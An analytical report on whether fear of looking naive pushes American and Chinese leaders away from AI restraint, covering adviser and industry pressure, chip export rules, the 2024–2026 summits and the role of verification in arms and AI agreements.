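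## Do advisers, legislators and companies push leaders harder than voters do?

Polls suggest that American voters would accept more restraint on AI than Trump favours, so the pressure on a president to race may come from advisers, legislators, generals and executives who follow China policy closely, rather than from voters. These insiders can cause a president political trouble long before an election.

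### Who sets the price of a choice

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders studies how American presidents have fought and ended wars in her book *The Insiders' Game*. According to a summary by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute (2024), she argues that elites constrain decisions about war and peace more than the public does. The elites she studies are legislators, military leaders and senior civilian officials. According to Karlin (2026), in *Shaping National Security Decisions*, these groups influence a president by making the president spend resources or face damaging information. At a Brookings event (2024), Saunders explained that leaders bargain with insiders through rewards and threats, including promotions, whereas voters have much more limited tools. Voters also know little about the details. In one survey that Karlin cites, only 8% could say how many combat troops the United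 States had in Iraq in 2012.

Insiders affect the blame threshold because what they tell the public partly determines a, the share of the damage that the public blames on a leader who misplaced trust. A general who calls an AI agreement naive raises a, and a senator who vouches for its inspectors lowers it.

In 2009 President Obama wanted a limited counterterrorism mission in Afghanistan, but his military leaders wanted a large troop increase. He approved 30,000 more troops and had every senior official read the plan and agree to it. Saunders calls this kind of pressure on Democratic presidents the "dove curse". But insiders can also restrain a hawk. In Lebanon in the early 1980s, Reagan wanted deeper military involvement than his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would support, and he pulled the Marines out in early 1984.

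Mathew Burrows, a former CIA analyst who reviewed Saunders's book alongside Karlin, objects that it mostly ignores the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy made a dovish bargain in 1962 by keeping Congress out of the decision and hiding his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Burrows also argues that Saunders's pattern of Republican hawks and Democratic doves no longer fits China policy, where both parties compete to sound harsher. Karlin accepts most of Saunders's argument but wants to know where insiders get their information and how they judge their own influence.

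The Cuban case is a weak guide for AI. A president could not hide an agreement that sent inspectors into private data centres, because the companies would have to let them in. Saunders's cases are also about using force, and nobody has tested her theory on an agreement to limit a technology.

### What hawkish advisers change

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, measured how much advisers matter, using records of 2,685 meetings that presidents from Harry Truman to Ronald Reagan held with their advisers between 1947 and 1988. They could not survey the 1,134 speakers, so they estimated each one's hawkishness, on a scale from 0 to 1, from details such as party, education and military service. They based these estimates on Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite had described both their backgrounds and their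 views on using force. They then found 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, such as threats or military moves, and 248 were cooperative.

The researchers gave more weight to advisers who spoke more. With other factors held equal, the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting was 0.125 for the least hawkish groups of advisers and 0.406 for the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference (0.252 against 0.257).

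Most meetings fell between those extremes, so a smaller difference is more informative. In the model, a group whose average score is 0.1 higher makes about 37% more conflictual decisions. In the data for 1954, Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, scored 0.72 and Vice President Nixon scored 0.42. If a third of a meeting's talk shifted from someone like Nixon to someone like Radford, the average would rise by 0.1.

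The evidence is against the explanation that presidents who already meant to be tough simply chose hawkish advisers. Hawkishness varied far more within administrations than between them, and the people whom presidents appointed were no closer to them in hawkishness than the runners-up for the same jobs. The relationship also held when the researchers looked at how often the United States entered military disputes instead of at the meetings. It is still a correlation, since a president who expects trouble may invite more hawks that week. The finding about presidents rests on only eight people, and one of them, Eisenhower, whom the method rates as fairly dovish, accounts for 329 of the 702 conflictual decisions.

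Jost and colleagues think that advisers mainly persuade. In a sample of meetings, about a third of the president's contributions asked for information or advice. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, and doves more about diplomacy. Speakers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend a conflictual policy than those at the 20th. The insiders Saunders describes can also threaten to make trouble for a president, which is a form of blame. Persuasion would work even on a president who didn't fear blame, so the influence of hawkish advisers is not in itself evidence of unequal blame. It also doesn't show that the tougher decisions were mistakes.

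### What advisers believe and what they say

If advisers have this much influence, it matters whether they say what they think. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals, most of them at think tanks, between August and October 2023, and interviewed 55 between August 2023 and July 2024. Respondents disliked the Chinese government, rating China 33 out of 100 on average, but disagreed about what to do. The table gives the answers from respondents promised anonymity, weighted to match the party balance of the Washington area.

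| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 93% |
| Without rapid action to contain China, US and allied security will be in jeopardy | 34% | 43% |
| Engagement with China was a failure in the long run | 28% | 43% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan if China invades | 57% | 24% |
| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78% | 13% |

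In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) surveyed 1,270 experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022 about China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of foreign infrastructure projects, and found only weak evidence of a consensus that China is a threat. Some experts are less hawkish than voters. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 27% of scholars and 50% of Americans favoured restricting scientific exchange with China, while 11% of scholars and 45% of Americans favoured limits on Chinese students. But scholars have a personal interest in both kinds of exchange, and few of them advise presidents.

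Cerny and Truex also asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China. About 22% said yes, including 34% of the least confrontational quarter of the sample and 16% of the most confrontational quarter. Of the 75 people who described the pressure, 60 said it was toward a harder line. A few had felt pressure toward a softer line, especially around international institutions, and some interviewees recalled that hawks had been the outsiders in the free-trade era.

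To test whether people change their answers under pressure, Cerny and Truex asked a random half of the sample to type their names before starting and promised the other half anonymity. If professionals exaggerate their toughness, those who gave their names should have sounded more hawkish, but the two halves differed little overall. Contrary to Cerny and Truex's prediction, junior staff did not react most. Senior staff who gave their names rated China about five points lower than anonymous senior staff did.

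The clear effect was among the 108 people who reported pressure. Those who had given their names were more inclined to call China an enemy and to want rapid containment, typically by a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison was exploratory, there were only about 50 people on each side, and the question about pressure came after the request for a name, which could have influenced who said yes. Some respondents with favourable views of China also quit when asked to identify themselves, which probably made the measured effect too small. Only the researchers could see the names, so the effect may be larger at a public hearing.

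The sample is also a problem because only 6.3% of the people contacted completed the survey, and 73% of those who did leaned Democratic. Cerny and Truex acknowledge that they are both Democrats whose public views many would consider less confrontational.

### How private doubt becomes public toughness

One interviewee spoke of "hawkflation" and guessed that colleagues whose real hawkishness was five out of ten talked as if it were seven. Outright lying seemed rare. More often, people who wanted cooperation began by stressing the threat from China so that listeners would take the rest of their argument seriously. Cerny and Truex call this "discourse mirroring". Hawks did not report needing to do the reverse.

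Speakers know that their own tough language is partly tactical but tend to take everyone else's at face value. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, when most people privately doubt a view but each believes that the others hold it. Cerny said at an event covered by The Wire China that the shared language may make people seem more confrontational than they are.

Suppose a president has nine advisers on the draft agreement. Six privately put the chance of cheating at 35% and three put it at 45%, so the average is about 38%, just below the 40% threshold for signing. The six do not want to look naive, so they also say 45%. The president hears nine matching estimates and races instead of signing. Each of the six has heard eight colleagues say 45% and thinks nobody else has doubts, so none speaks up next time. The president cannot fix this by subtracting ten points from every estimate,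 because three of the advisers meant what they said.

An interviewee gave an example of why the cautious answer is safer for an adviser. Campaigners had warned that metro cars from a Chinese state-owned company might be spying devices. The interviewee thought this unlikely but could not say it was impossible. An adviser asked whether China could hide a data centre from inspectors is in the same position. If the adviser says "probably not" and one turns up, everyone will remember, whereas no later event can prove "possibly" wrong.

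It is unclear how much of this pressure reaches the president. Open disagreement was common in the Cold War meetings that Jost and colleagues sampled, with at least one participant dissenting in 64% of them. Most of Cerny and Truex's respondents were outside government, and those who hoped to join it felt the pressure more. The pressure may therefore have its strongest effect on who gets appointed. Several interviewees had concluded that their views on China or their past work would keep them out of government, where they could have raised their doubts with the president.

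### Companies and the race with China

American AI companies and investors have promoted the idea of a race since about 2017. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the campaign. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America "Must Win the AI War". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website arguing that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements with a similar message in 2025. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

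Many of these companies stood to gain. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and the industry later put money into the midterms. A New Yorker report cited by Transformer says Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. The report says one official concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

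A financial interest does not make an argument false, and the companies give reasons for their views. Wang told Congress that the country that best integrates AI into its armed forces will win wars. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2018 that strict American rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms take the market because their rules are looser. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that an authoritarian state with powerful AI could overtake democracies economically and militarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres soon after publishing his essays on the race. The fund gives him a motive to exaggerate, but a sincere believer would also make those investments.

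Transformer has interests too. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls, and the article's writer co-wrote a paper criticising the race story.

AI companies agree that America is in a race with China but disagree on how to win it. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China. Nvidia calls such limits misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology, and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed stronger limits. Anthropic and Nvidia would therefore push a president in opposite directions on trade with China. But several of these companies oppose rules that might slow them down, which would give them as much reason to oppose an agreement with Beijing as a law from Congress.

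Not every company leader has pushed in that direction. Graylin reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis say they would slow down if China would, and Amodei gave money in the 2026 midterms to the side that wanted stricter rules. A developer that slows alone loses customers to its rivals, but an agreement that bound everyone would remove that disadvantage. Leaders who mean what they say should therefore support a president who negotiates one. But they can also use the claim that China would not slow down as a permanent excuse, and only a real Chinese offer would show whether they mean it.

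The rhetoric also has an effect in China. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. If that is typical, American companies that talk up the race are weakening the people in Beijing most likely to keep an agreement, which raises q.

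### Legislators on both sides

Members of Congress answer to voters, but they also influence how voters judge presidents. In the review of Saunders's book, Burrows quotes analysts who found that legislators who want a more moderate China policy worry about looking weak or un-American. A professional interviewed by Cerny and Truex called being harsh on China "a no-lose proposition" for a candidate. Legislators sometimes go further than presidents want. In 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan against the wishes of the Biden administration, which was trying to calm relations with Beijing.

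At a 2026 Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. The week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. His case suggests that an official can sound tough about China's role in AI while preparing to negotiate over it, and that the tough talk may make negotiating politically safer at home.

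Other legislators pushed Trump toward an agreement. On 23 September 2026, the day before his planned summit with Xi, 17 senators wrote to ask him to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails for developing, testing and using the most advanced AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The senators, including Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the talks to cover human control of autonomous systems and technical ways to verify compliance by both sides. They presented cooperation as a way to protect American "safety and leadership", language close to what Cerny and Truex's interviewees used to avoid looking naive.

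The letter made it politically safer for Trump to talk to Xi, because senators who have asked in writing for an agreement cannot easily attack a president for seeking one. It gave him less protection if China cheated. The senators asked for an agreement with verification, so if one failed they could say that Trump had negotiated it badly. A treaty also needs 67 votes when the whole Senate is present, and only 17 senators signed the letter. The other 50 votes would have to include many Republicans, who have more to fear from a primary opponent calling them soft on China than from a general-election voter who wants AI to slow down.

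## Does fear of looking naive explain what Washington and Beijing have done on AI?

When senators ask for an agreement but could still blame the president if it failed, he has a reason to agree to as little as possible. A government acting on that reason would play down the rival's offers so that refusing them seemed like no loss. It would keep agreements narrow and avoid writing them down, so that there were fewer clauses the rival could be seen to break. It would pair each concession with tough language or a tough measure. It would pull back after any embarrassment involving China, even one unrelated to whether China keeps agreements.

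Other motives lead to much of the same conduct. A president may sincerely believe that losing the AI race would be disastrous, want American companies to make money, or dislike regulation in general. He may also feel free to bargain because voters already consider him tough, which is the hawk's advantage. These explanations lead to different predictions mainly about chips and about rules unrelated to China.

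| Motive | Sell advanced chips to China? | Agree limits with China? | Accept AI rules from allies or Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of looking naive | No | Only small, vague ones | No clear prediction |
| Belief that the AI lead is decisive | No | Only if the lead survives | Only if they cost little time |
| Commercial interest | Yes | Only if they spare American products | Mostly no |
| Dislike of regulation | No clear prediction | Only voluntary ones | No |
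| A hawk's freedom to deal | Possibly | Yes, including bold ones | No clear prediction |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology.

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it. China had never made this statement before, according to the KIOS public radio report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

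The agreement was as narrow as the argument predicts, but both governments put it in writing. If China had secretly let a computer control its missiles, the United States would still have had its own deterrent, so C, the loss from being cheated, was small, and even a fairly suspicious leader could sign. Biden had little to fear from voters, since his party had lost the presidential election 11 days earlier. He did not use that freedom to make a larger agreement, and his staff were meanwhile urging Trump's incoming team to keep the controls on chip exports. Fear of looking soft could explain this caution, but so could having only two months left in office.

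### Selling chips in the middle of a race

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". Under the plan, agencies were to remove rules that slowed developers, promote American AI systems among allies and enforce the chip controls more strictly. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. Washington did not take up the offer. Fear of being drawn into a Chinese scheme would explain this, but so would a general dislike of international rules.

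The administration's decisions on chips are much harder to reconcile with the argument. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the measure of processing power in US export rules.

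Selling a rival the equipment it needs to catch up is easy to attack as naive, so a president mainly concerned with avoiding that charge would have left the ban in place. The sales are also evidence that the government does not sincerely believe a small lead in AI decides everything, because a government that did would not shorten its own lead for a quarter of Nvidia's revenue.

Commercial interest is a better explanation, since both Nvidia and the Treasury stood to gain. Officials also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Bargaining may have mattered too. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In the autumn of 2025 the two governments reached a truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths for a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time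 that China held a "sword" over the United States, according to Newsmax's *Bessent* (2025). A government under that kind of threat has reason to keep something the other side wants.

Bessent's language about the truce fits the argument. He called China an "unreliable partner", dismissed a newspaper's criticism as "naïve" and said that earlier administrations had been "asleep at the switch". He was talking about trade, but his remarks show that officials accuse others of naivety before they can be accused of it themselves.

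The chip sales are consistent with a weaker version of the argument. A seller is paid at once and relies little on the buyer's promises, whereas a leader who signs a limit on AI depends on the rival keeping its word for years. Trump may therefore be willing to look friendly to Beijing and still fear being cheated by it.

### A channel for undefined incidents

Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that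 threatened national security. Berkowitz noted that the published terms did not define an incident or specify what each side would have to tell the other.

Such an agreement is almost impossible to violate. If a Chinese system caused damage abroad and Beijing stayed silent, it could say the event was not serious enough to report. This protects both leaders from blame but makes the channel less useful, because each government will find the other's silence hard to interpret.

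Trump could have asked for more without much risk from Congress, since 17 senators had just asked him in writing for a formal agreement. Instead, according to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

Kratsios objected to international control in general, not just to control involving China. The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies that includes many American allies, not to govern AI. A government worried mainly about Chinese cheating would find common rules with Germany or Japan easier to accept. Resistance to rules with allies as well as with China suggests that a dislike of regulation explains at least the dialogue's modest scope.

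### Ten days in November

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes engagement between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said both countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. The September fact sheet had promised a less specific exchange of views on risks and benefits, so the language became tougher as the agenda grew.

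On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced new limits on China's access to chips. Earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but left it unclear whether those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence for any data centre in the world that it knows will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

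The rule followed an embarrassing New York Times report that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless and a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. According to The Vanguard USA, Huang resigned days before the rule appeared. He had apparently returned by 1 December, when The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* again described him as chief executive.

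The timing fits the prediction that governments retreat after an embarrassment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the rule came amid worry about chips reaching China and forecasts of intense scrutiny by Congress. But the idea was older than the scandal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's note, says BIS had already supported a bill to give it power over remote access. BIS had also once advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, so officials had known about the gap for some time. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content. The congressional elections and the approaching summit fell within the same few weeks, so we cannot tell from the date which of them mattered.

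BIS (2026) said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom credit others with their own rules, and WilmerHale read the phrase as a sign of a dispute within the government. Bessent, whose department wrote the rule, also led the work on the incident channel, so he was responsible for both a concession to Beijing and a measure against it. He had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips but played them down on 20 November. If officials had been competing to look tough, Commerce would have had a strong reason to claim credit for the rule.

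The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Officials who wanted only to please Xi could have waited a week. At the meeting, the two presidents reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. The public learned of it from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi asked that AI "remains under human control" without mentioning military use. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

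| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | The use of nuclear weapons | Major military actions |
| White House record | Written statement | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese record | Echoed in the official summary | Human control of AI, with no reference to military use in the quoted line |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement but binds its parties less clearly. That is roughly the reverse of what the hawk's advantage predicts, since the president with the tougher reputation should have been freer to sign something definite. Fear of a broken promise would explain the difference, and so would military interest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries can. On 30 September the US defence secretary,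 Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Armed forces with such plans would prefer that politicians leave the word "major" undefined.

Bessent also presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements, according to Reuters. An administration ashamed of trusting Xi would have said less about it. He protected himself instead by insisting that the agreement had no bearing on the AI race, about which he said, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

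In the same interview, Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy and credited this to Trump's "very firm line". Trump had allowed China to buy the H200 less than a year before. Bessent was now presenting that permission as a limit, which suggests that the administration wanted the policy to sound tougher than it was when Trump adopted it.

### What Trump objects to

Trump's public position on AI limits softened during the autumn. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, and on 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed care. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations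 for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Washington on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails", and added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd.

In these remarks he objected to losing wealth, leadership and independence, and did not mention Chinese cheating. Suppose a president thinks that limits would destroy so much wealth that mutual restraint is worth only 55 points instead of the 90 in the draft agreement, while an open race is still worth 50. R is then 5 instead of 40. With C still at 60, the threshold falls to 5/65, or about 8%, so he would refuse to sign with almost any rival, even if he did not distrust Xi or fear the voters. He might be badly wrong about the value of restraint because he misjudged AI rather than China.

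Commercial interest is a single motive that could explain the vague dialogue, the resistance to the G20 and the chip sales. It fits the November rule less well, because restricting chip rentals loses companies customers. In that case, security officials and worried legislators seem to have prevailed over commercial interests.

Fear of blame may also have begun to push Trump toward restraint. Between his remarks in September and his softer ones in November, his party lost an election in which some candidates who wanted stricter AI rules did well. He cannot run for a third term, but he still needs votes in Congress. The softer remarks might also have been a courtesy to his host in Shenzhen, and one election is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

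### Beijing's reasons for not slowing down

Xi has asked for cooperation on safety, but his reported remarks from Lima and Shenzhen contain no offer to slow AI development. In Lima he spent much of his opening statement on technology and criticised "small yard, high fences", the American policy of tightly guarding a few technologies. In Shenzhen he said the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

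A country that is behind has a reason to refuse a slowdown, because a joint halt would preserve the gap. China's attitude to nuclear weapons is similar. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, compared with 1,770 for the United States, and expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. An early limit would have stopped that growth, and Asia Financial reports that Beijing had long resisted American requests for arms control talks.

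The chip controls make a slowdown look even worse to Beijing. If China agreed to train smaller models while Washington kept restricting chips, it would give up progress and still lose access to equipment. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States would have more computing power to race with. C is therefore large for Beijing, and each tightening of the controls makes it larger. American officials who see the controls as insurance against Chinese cheating may overlook this, as the illusion of transparency would predict.

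Chinese leaders can also look naive at home. The government has told its citizens that the trade dispute is a national struggle, and a leader who had relied on American chips would have been embarrassed in April 2025, when Washington cut off sales of Nvidia's H20. After Washington restored the sales, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own industry. A fear of looking dependent and a sensible industrial strategy would both lead China to order few chips, and outsiders can hardly tell which matters more because Chinese leaders do not debate such choices in public.

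Xi, however, does not seem very afraid of being seen to trust Americans. He received Trump in Beijing in May and in Shenzhen in November, visited Washington in between, and let state media publish his appeal for cooperation. The appeal carried little risk for him, since it committed China to nothing specific and contrasted well with Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" at the same summit.

### The calls of 30 November

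On 30 November the heads of two leading American AI companies called for limits on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in each company. He wants the government to have the power to halt development of dangerous models. He also urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to build later ones, The Business Times reports. His company, Anthropic, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a shorter waiting period of 14 days, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

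Later that day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI said it had paused work on its strongest models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Companies in the same country, under the same laws, thus face a smaller version of the problem between Washington and Beijing.

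Neither company proposed to stop. Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he suggested that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. In the new essay, he supports coordination with China but wants to keep the export controls. Amodei and OpenAI also backed three bills that would track Nvidia's chips abroad, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

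Fear of looking naive would lead someone to pair a request for restraint with tougher measures against China. So would a belief that AI is dangerous and that China must not lead, and Anthropic has long supported export controls. The evidence for a commercial motive is mixed. Controls hold back Chinese competitors, and a law that slowed every American developer would spare Anthropic from slowing alone. But Anthropic had already accepted a delay without such a law, which is some evidence that its leaders mean what they say about the danger.

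The six-week delay is small compared with the American lead. If Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, the delay would use up about a fifth of the gap even if they did not slow down. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model would use up more, up to nearly half, although developers could do other work in the meantime and followers would have less to copy. Amodei's proposal therefore risks some of the lead without any promise from Beijing, which shows that fear of falling behind does not rule out every unilateral step.

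Others want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such politicians would blame a president for racing, so Trump now faces criticism from both directions.

At the start of December, legislators were negotiating to add the three chip bills to defence legislation that had to pass before the end of the year. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because the administration already allows China no chip more advanced than the H200. But Trump can change that policy himself. If the ban became law, he could not offer Beijing Blackwell chips for 18 months, even in exchange for a limit on AI.

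## Can verification protect a leader who agrees to restraint?

The 17 senators who asked Trump to negotiate an AI agreement with Xi also wanted technical ways to check that both sides were keeping it. Vice President JD Vance has explained why such checks matter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, reports that when he was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because the United States might pause and China might not.

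Verification can limit the harm if the rival cheats, because the country finds out early and can respond. It can also give the leader a defence against blame, because a leader who insisted on inspectors did not simply take the rival's word. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the verification hardware company Amodo, says the two countries could slow AI without having to "naively trust" each other.

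### What early detection changes

In the draft agreement, the country lost 60 points if it was cheated and 40 if it raced needlessly. Suppose the loss from cheating builds up steadily over 18 months of secret training. If inspectors expose the cheating and the country responds six months into the training, it loses only 20 points. The country's threshold then rises from 40% to 40/60, or 67%. The leader's own threshold, with blame shares of 0.9 for misplaced trust and 0.3 for misplaced suspicion, rises from 18% to 40%. If voters also accept that the leader took sensible precautions, the blame share for misplaced trust might fall to 0.5, which would raise the leader's threshold to about 55%.

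| | Country's threshold | Leader's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 40% | 18% |
| Early detection | 67% | 40% |
| Early detection and a lower share of blame | 67% | 55% |

At a 30% chance of cheating, a leader who cares only about blame would refuse an unverified agreement but sign a verified one. A gap between leader and country remains in every row, so verification reduces the effect of unequal blame but does not remove it.

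The fall in blame from 0.9 to 0.5 is an assumption, and no published survey has tested it for an AI agreement. Inspections could even increase the blame, because they could reveal cheating that voters might otherwise never see. If voters would learn of a violation only half the time without inspectors, the leader's average share of the blame would be 0.45 (half of 0.9), slightly less than the 0.5 the leader would bear if inspectors always exposed the violation. Inspections would then help this leader only by making the loss smaller.

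Verification can also make a refusal harder to defend. If Washington turned down a public offer from Beijing to admit inspectors, voters would have some evidence that Beijing meant to comply.

### From SALT II to the INF Treaty

The SALT II treaty, which President Jimmy Carter signed with the Soviet Union in June 1979, capped long-range missiles and bombers. Each side was to check the other's compliance using its own satellites, radars and listening posts. Earlier that year, the revolution in Iran had closed two American posts that recorded signals from Soviet missile tests. Senator John Glenn, a fellow Democrat, said he could not support the treaty until the United States had restored its ability to monitor those tests.

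Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, argued that the country needed only to detect cheating large enough to matter, in time to respond. In the threshold rule's terms, he was promising a small C, not certain detection. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by just nine votes to six. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and it never voted. Opponents also disliked the treaty's terms, so verification was not the only reason it failed, but the dispute over verification took up some of the months when it might have passed.

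Reagan did better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He liked to repeat a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and the treaty let inspectors visit missile bases and stationed them outside a missile factory in each country. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) quotes his secretary of state, George Shultz, telling the Senate that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

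Besides inspections, Reagan had two advantages over Carter. He was a hawk, and his treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Some conservatives still compared him to Neville Chamberlain. The comparison with Carter therefore shows that good verification and political success can go together, but not how much verification contributed to the success.

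The INF Treaty's factory inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in 2008, accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Few people blamed Reagan, who had left office 25 years before the accusation.

### A radar in the wrong place

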